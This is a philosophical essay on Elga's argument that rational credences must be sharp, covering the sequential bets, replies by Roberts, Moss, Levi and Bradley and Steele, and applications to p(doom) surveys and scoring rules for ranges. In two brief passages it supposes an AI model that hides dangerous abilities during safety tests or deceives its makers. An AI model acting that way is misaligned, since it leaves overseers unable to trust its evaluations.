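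Supporters of such a rule have to specify which decisions belong together. If the rule covered everything a person ever decides, it would gradually restrict her choices, much as narrowing does, but without changing her opinions. She would also violate it by buying the bookie's tickets at ten o'clock and refusing them at five past. Mahtani suggests that supporters could limit the rule to series of acts with some special feature, such as the agent's seeing them as parts of a larger action. The two bets might then count as one sequence, while the bookie's two visits might not.

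The same question arises for Joyce's 2010 idea that an agent may act as if her beliefs were more exact than they are. She can refuse both of Elga's bets if they count as two decisions, but not if they count as one, because she would then have to use the same probability for both.

The Sally case remains a problem even with a good account of what counts as a sequence. Supporters might say that refusing Bet B is in itself permissible in both of her situations. Elga replies that an agent who wants to be perfectly rational must then avoid irrational sequences as well as irrational acts. After refusing Bet A, Sally can stay perfectly rational only by taking Bet B, but she can refuse Bet B when it is offered alone. So under the proposal, her requirements still differ between the two situations.

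Elga's objection to the planning and sequence proposals assumes that a past choice cannot affect what is rational now unless it changes the agent's beliefs, her options or the outcomes she cares about. Decision theorists call this assumption separability. It is plausible for someone who cares only about money, but both proposals have to deny it.

But separability doesn't show that imprecise credences are irrational. Suppose that Elga is right about Sally, and that Bet B is optional when it comes alone. Then she may also refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. If a perfectly rational agent never refuses both, she should not have refused Bet A. The Sally case is compatible with this, because a bet that is still to come can change what accepting Bet A leads to, while a bet she has already refused doesn't change what Bet B pays. Sud's rule gives these verdicts. The Sally case therefore counts against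 the planning and sequence proposals but not against the look-ahead replies.

### Imprecision as vagueness

Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries to keep the main premise and agree with Elga about Sally. He treats an imprecise credence as a vague one. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Under supervaluationism, one theory of vagueness, a statement about baldness is definitely true if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. Roberts applies this to the phrase "your credence function", treating each member of the credal set as one way of making the phrase exact.

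An act is then rational, as usual, if it has the highest expected value by the agent's credences. If it has the highest expected value on some of the probability functions in her set but not on others, there is no definite answer about whether she may do it. If she has refused both bets, where she went wrong depends on which function is used.

| Probability of H | Which refusal was a mistake |
|---|---|
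| 10% to 40% | Refusing Bet A |
| Between 40% and 60% | Both refusals |
| 60% to 80% | Refusing Bet B |

Every row contains a mistake, so she has definitely made at least one, although for each refusal it is indefinite whether it was wrong. The same reasoning handles Sally's case. After she refuses Bet A, it isn't definitely true that she must take Bet B, because if rain is less than 40% likely, refusing Bet A was a mistake and taking Bet B would be another. The functions disagree about Bet B in the same way when it is offered alone. What she is rationally required to do is therefore the same in both situations, but it is indefinite what that is. Susanna Rinard developed a decision theory along these lines in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015).

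Roberts accepts that what rationality requires will sometimes be indeterminate. His view has two further problems for a defender of ranges. Elga wanted Bet B to be optional when it comes alone, but on Roberts's view it is optional only on functions that put H at exactly 40%. Roberts also says that some particular number *is* the agent's credence, even if it is indeterminate which. That comes close to granting Elga's conclusion, since she has a sharp credence on every way of resolving the indeterminacy.

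### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Sarah Moss, whose account Lennertz sets out and develops, thinks that an agent with a range of credences always acts on one exact credence from that range, which Moss says the agent "identifies with". No general rule determines which one to pick, and the agent may rationally identify with different ones at different times. This is a little like narrowing, except that the agent's actual credence in H stays imprecise throughout.

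In Moss's main example, your elderly mother has to move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. A psychologist will soon recommend one or the other. After agonizing, you conclude she will probably be happier with you. A friend offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would enjoy riding the buses. The next morning you have learned nothing new, but you now think she would be happier with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you will need the miles to visit. If you had made both trades, you would be one ticket better off. Moss thinks you have done nothing irrational, and that saying otherwise overlooks "a simple and familiar way in which we can rationally change our minds".

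The example also shows how being undecided differs from being indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an indifferent person will switch for any small improvement, but an undecided person may not. Here the second friend offers a better rate, six tickets instead of five, and you still turn it down.

Moss thinks that refusing both of Elga's bets is typically irrational when they come in quick succession, but can be reasonable when there is a night between them. This is because people can rarely switch quickly or easily from identifying with one credence to identifying with another. Someone who refuses Bet A because rain seems likely usually can't refuse Bet B a few seconds later because rain seems unlikely.

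Moss says little about what it is to identify with a credence. Lennertz argues that it is a form of acceptance, which means taking something for granted for a particular purpose whether or not you believe it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, and a builder whose subcontractors quote price ranges can plan as if each will charge the top of the range. Similarly, you could accept that there is a 70% chance that your mother will be happier with you while you decide about the bus tickets.

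This is a believable picture of how people make hard decisions, but it is less clear that it meets Elga's challenge. He is asking about perfectly rational agents, and the limit on quick changes comes from human psychology. An agent who could switch from 80% to 10% in a second could apparently refuse both bets without fault, unless Moss adds a rule against it. Elga could also say that the story about the mother violates his stipulation that the agent doesn't change her mind between the bets. Moss can answer that the underlying range never changes, but what you say about your mother on the second morning sounds very much like a new opinion.

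### Letting the agent refuse both bets

Levi anticipated the problem and accepted the result. According to Elga, Levi thought it followed unavoidably from letting rational agents have indeterminate probabilities, which he found overwhelmingly plausible, and that ruling it out would impose "an excessive rigidity" on our judgments of probability over time. Seidenfeld took a similar view in 1984. He had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld wasn't sure that this was cowardice, but he was sure "that cowards may be rational".

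Refusing both bets only forgoes a gain, so it is easier to excuse than accepting a sure loss. But the permissive rule that allows the refusal can also allow a sure loss if someone offers the agent the other side of each bet, one after the other, and the agent accepts both.

- The reverse of Bet A wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false. It is worth $5 on the function that puts H at 80%.
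- The reverse of Bet B loses $15 if H is true and wins $10 if it is false. It is worth $7.50 on the function that puts H at 10%.

E-admissibility lets her accept both reverse bets, and she then loses $5 whatever happens. Levi's further test, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, would make her refuse both. Anyone who relies on E-admissibility alone has to defend permitting a sure loss as well as permitting caution.

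Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. One of them is that an agent's choices must never add up to a dominated sequence. They object that this standard is useless to someone deciding what to do, because she can only make the best choice from the options she has at the time. She never chooses between accepting both bets and refusing both. She first decides about Bet A alone. If she refuses it, she then chooses whether to accept Bet B, and neither accepting nor refusing is better in every case. Bradley and Steele also deny that her decision about Bet B has to be independent of her decision about Bet A.

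The natural rejoinder, that she can foresee the whole problem, doesn't by itself refute Bradley and Steele. Foresight makes it a mistake to refuse Bet A only if accepting it would make her much more likely to take Bet B. If she expects to refuse Bet B either way, she can foresee ending up with nothing, but refusing Bet A is still best if H is 80% likely, because accepting it wouldn't get her the $5. A critic can still ask why she expects to refuse Bet B after accepting Bet A. That would make sense only if H were at most 40% likely, and she is refusing Bet A because she takes H to be at least 60% likely. So she expects to act soon on a probability that she is now ignoring. Levi would say that she is free to do this, and Elga would say that this freedom is what is wrong with having a range of probabilities.

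Bradley and Steele's argument may also prove too much. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. Starting with tea, she pays for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and ends up with the same drink and three cents less. She never had to choose between keeping her tea and having the same tea with three cents less, but most philosophers would still say that something is wrong with her preferences. Bradley and Steele could reply that her preferences require her to make each swap, whereas a range of probabilities only permits the agent to refuse each bet. That difference is real, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks, as Elga and Mahtani do, that a rational agent isn't even permitted to refuse both bets.

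## Whether a credence in AI catastrophe should be a single number

Elga's conclusion applies to credences in every proposition, including the proposition that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who work on AI call this credence p(doom) and usually state it as one number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September 2026 when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the figure at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

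The evidence for these numbers resembles the evidence about the stranger's bag. AI has never caused a catastrophe on that scale, so nobody can estimate the chance from a record of similar cases, and no symmetry suggests even odds. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) compares the situation to rolling a die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the hidden faces, though 1/3 is a natural guess because a third of the visible faces have stars. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is like the uncertainty about the hidden faces, not the uncertainty about the roll.

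The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts AI with asteroids. Each new sighting of an asteroid bears directly on whether it will hit the Earth, so astronomers who start with different opinions end up with nearly the same estimate. Another year without an AI catastrophe does much less to bring opinions together, because people who expect a catastrophe later and people who expect none both predicted a quiet year. They may also draw opposite lessons from the same event. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the scare will bring regulation in time.

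The essay goes too far in treating such evidence as almost powerless. A theory on which advanced AI will deceive its makers also makes predictions about today's models, which people can test and may find to be false. But the contrast with asteroids helps explain why well-informed people still disagree so much.

### What people mean by a range

Someone who says that p(doom) is "10% to 80%" may mean that different people give different numbers. Lohn cites a study in which a skeptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists who study the same scans and give chances of heart failure from 0.1% to 99%. Such disagreement is a fair reason to doubt the researchers' expertise, but each researcher might still have a sharp credence.

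Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of those alive at the start of some five-year period are dead by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
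|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Other surveys define catastrophe differently. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, so the two groups probably had different kinds of event in mind.

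Individual forecasters are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between forecasters and about half from each forecaster's own uncertainty. But a forecaster can be unsure without having imprecise credences. They may have little idea how much electricity AI will use in 2030 and still have an exact credence in each possible amount.

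A range can also come from a model. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of routes to catastrophe, in which users enter their own probabilities and see how the total changes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. If each has a 46% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 10%, and if each has a 93% chance, the total is about 80%. A user who tries both learns how much the total depends on her inputs. If she thinks the two sets of inputs are equally likely to be right, her own credence is 45%.

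Or the speaker may have a sharp credence that she expects to revise. Suppose that her p(doom) is 40% and she knows that next year's research will move it to either 10% or 80%. If she is rational, her present credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so she must give the drop a probability of 4/7 and the rise 3/7. Today she would still bet according to her credence of 40%.

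Finally, she may have an imprecise credence, so that no single number describes her opinion even now. Elga's argument is only about imprecise credences, so it gives no reason to stop publishing the spread of expert opinion or the range of results from a model.

### A sharp credence without confidence in it

If Elga is right, an ideal agent has one exact p(doom). Another ideal agent with the same evidence could have a different one, since sharpness does not imply Uniqueness. The essay on unprecedented catastrophes is therefore compatible with Elga's view. Its ideal reasoners each have exact probabilities, and it argues only that the evidence would not make those probabilities converge.

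An ideal agent also need not think her number is well supported. Carr (2019) bases an alternative to credal sets on this point in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. On Carr's view, someone with unclear evidence can have a sharp credence and be uncertain whether it is the one her evidence supports. A person whose p(doom) is 30% might think it quite possible that the rational response to her evidence is 10% or 60%.

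Carr first asks defenders of ranges why a range should stop at 80% and not at 80.001%. If they say that several ranges are reasonable, a defender of sharp credences can say the same about several numbers. If they insist on a range of 0 to 100% whenever the objective chances are unknown, nearly all our uncertain credences will have that range, and we could hardly be more confident of one thing than another.

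A better answer is that the edges of the credal set are vague, which one can model by giving some functions in the set more weight than others. Carr argues that these weights are just the agent's credences about what her evidence supports. The agent can then average the functions using these weights and act on the result, which makes the credal set unnecessary.

This gives Carr a reply to one of Joyce's best examples. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and treat every bias as equally likely. You must then give a probability of exactly 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether your evidence shows that betting on the die instead would be a mistake. Carr answers that it may not, and that you can prefer the bet on the coin while being unsure whether your evidence justifies that preference.

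When offered a bet, Carr's agent normally acts on her credence in H rather than on her credence that she has judged the evidence correctly, so Elga's two bets pose no problem for her.

A critic can object that the weights are as hard to justify as the original number. Someone with no idea whether 20% or 50% is the better response to the evidence about AI has no obvious way to weight them, and if she uses a range of weights, her credence is imprecise again. Carr offers no method for finding the right credence, and thinks that offering one would undermine her view. Carr therefore has a good answer to the objection that sharp credences are overconfident, but a weaker answer to the objection that they are arbitrary.

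Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Suppose an expert assigns 10% to certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 20% to certainty that it won't, and 70% to ignorance. In Lohn's terms, the expert's "Belief" in catastrophe is 10%, and its "Plausibility", which is everything except the 20% assigned to certainty that it won't happen, is 80%. Lohn calculates the expert's probability as 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 45%.

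If she bets as though the probability is 33%, then 10% and 80% only describe her evidence, and Elga has no objection. If she wants the whole range to guide her choices, she needs a decision rule, and Elga's objection applies again. Lohn mainly wants experts to communicate risk more clearly, and admits that the methods for combining several experts' answers can give strange results.

### Applying the two bets to AI

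If H is human extinction, Bet B pays $15 when nobody is alive to spend it, and Bet A's $10 loss costs nothing. Anyone who thinks survival is possible should then take Bet A and refuse Bet B, whether her credence is sharp or imprecise. But paying part of the money in advance restores the original payoffs:

- Bet A: she pays $10 now and receives $25 later if there is no catastrophe.
- Bet B: she receives $15 now and pays $25 later if there is no catastrophe.

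If she accepts both, the later payments cancel and she has $5 today. This works only if she can enjoy the money before any catastrophe and values present and future dollars equally. With those assumptions, Elga's argument applies to p(doom) too.

The argument is much harder to apply to AI policy. Elga assumes that taking a bet doesn't affect H, whereas the purpose of AI safety policy is to make a catastrophe less likely. Without that assumption, one can't show that an option is better just by comparing the results if H is true and if H is false. If one could, a student could conclude that she shouldn't study, because whether she passes or fails, she will be happier not having studied. Similarly, two AI projects might together earn $5 million whether or not a catastrophe follows, but also make a catastrophe more likely. Refusing both could then be the only sensible choice, even for someone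 with a sharp credence.

Elga's argument also assumes that a person's opinion stays the same between the two bets, but a funder who rejects one grant in March and the opposite grant in September may have revised her opinion because new evidence arrived in between.

The bets do fit some narrower choices. Suppose that a company has finished training a model, and let H be the proposition that this model hides dangerous abilities during safety tests. A funder who cannot change that fact is considering two grants of $10,000 each:

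- Grant A pays for ordinary tests, which will save other researchers $25,000 of work if the model is hiding nothing and will be useless if it is.
- Grant B pays for tools that detect hidden abilities, which will save $25,000 of work if the model is hiding something and will otherwise be useless.

She cares only about savings minus costs. She knows about both grants, will decide about Grant A today and Grant B tomorrow, and will learn nothing overnight. Her payoffs are the same as in Elga's bets, but in thousands of dollars.

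| Credence in H | Value of Grant A | Value of Grant B | What she should fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +$7,500 | −$2,500 | Grant A |
| 50% | +$2,500 | +$2,500 | Both |
| 70% | −$2,500 | +$7,500 | Grant B |
| 10% to 80% | −$5,000 to +$12,500 | −$7,500 to +$10,000 | Depends on her decision rule |

If her credence is a range, a permissive rule lets her reject both grants and give up a sure gain of $5,000. If she follows maximin and looks ahead, she funds both. The gain is sure only because the grants are exact opposites, which real grants rarely are. Elga needs only one possible case to make his point about ideal rationality, but a real funder with imprecise credences will seldom have a sure gain to lose.

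### Whether imprecision leaves altruists without reasons

Some effective altruists argue that we know so little about the long-run effects of our actions that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action over another. This argument relies on imprecise credences. It didn't worry Grilo when he posted Elga's paper, because he agrees with Elga that credences should be sharp.

Anthony DiGiovanni, drawing on earlier work with Jesse Clifton, defends imprecision. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, someone has a credence of 45% to 65% that pausing AI development would reduce existential risk. If a few thousand more people sign an open letter calling for a pause, she may stay undecided, as in Moss's bus ticket example, because her range shifts only slightly and still includes values on both sides of 50%. DiGiovanni says that she can then choose for other reasons, such as a duty to help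 end an ongoing wrong. DiGiovanni also agrees with St Jules that people with imprecise credences can avoid dominated sequences of choices. Bradley and Steele deny that rationality always requires avoiding such sequences.

Altruistic choices can still be comparable when the range for p(doom) is wide. If a safety program would cut the risk by a tenth of its value, whatever that value is, it removes one percentage point at 10% and eight points at 80%, so it is the better choice under every function in the credal set. The difficulty arises when the program helps under some functions but not others. DiGiovanni suggests this could happen if, for example, safety work displaces something better or leads people to push for a worse kind of pause.

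Sharp credences would let Grilo rank the options, but the ranking might rest on a number that the evidence doesn't favor over nearby numbers. Given the same evidence, one ideal agent might expect a pause to do good and another might expect it to do harm. Each would have a reason to act, but that reason need not persuade the other. DiGiovanni grants that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary too, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

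Forecasters' track records offer some support for exact numbers. The best forecasters of political events give precise probabilities and do much better than chance, so replacing their numbers with wide ranges might throw away information. DiGiovanni replies that success with political events is weak evidence about forecasts of the far future, which nobody has checked. That seems right, but forecasters can build a record on AI events in the next few years.

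### Scoring a range

People have a practical reason to report single numbers in forecasting contests, because the scoring rules are designed for single numbers. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone whose credence is 40% expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 40% and 0.25 if she reports 50%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster with a sharp credence expects to do best by reporting exactly that credence.

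No strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise forecasts under the standard conditions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use this result against Joyce, who holds both that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that credences may be imprecise. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version of it in which an honest report must score at least as well as any other on every probability function in the forecaster's credal set. Only a rule that gives every report the same score meets that requirement, and under such a rule the forecaster has no reason to be honest.

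Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the forecaster a share of what the forecast's user earns from her decision. The user announces only that she will choose at random, after receiving the report, how to turn the range into one number. Announcing a fixed rule wouldn't be enough, because if she always acted on the midpoint, a forecaster whose credence is 10% to 80% would do just as well by reporting 45%.

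Suppose the user will pick a random position along the reported range, with every position equally likely, and the forecaster's reward follows the Brier score. If her range is 10% to 80% but she reports 30% to 60%, a draw at the bottom uses 30% instead of 10%, and a draw at the top uses 60% instead of 80%. Averaged over all positions, the false report makes her expected score about 0.013 worse than an honest one would, so an honest report is her best choice.

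This shows that a contest could reward honest ranges, but it doesn't answer Elga's argument. The forecaster has to judge each possible draw by the matching point in her own range, so the scheme gives her a rule for turning her imprecise credence into a number. The user of the report still has to decide how to act on it. If the user draws one number from 10% to 80% and applies it to both of Elga's bets, she will never refuse both. If she draws a new number for each bet, she will refuse Bet A with probability 2/7 and Bet B with probability 3/7, so she has about a 12% chance of refusing both.

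Neither kind of scoring can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward, but contests can score forecasts of smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Their median answer was 62%.
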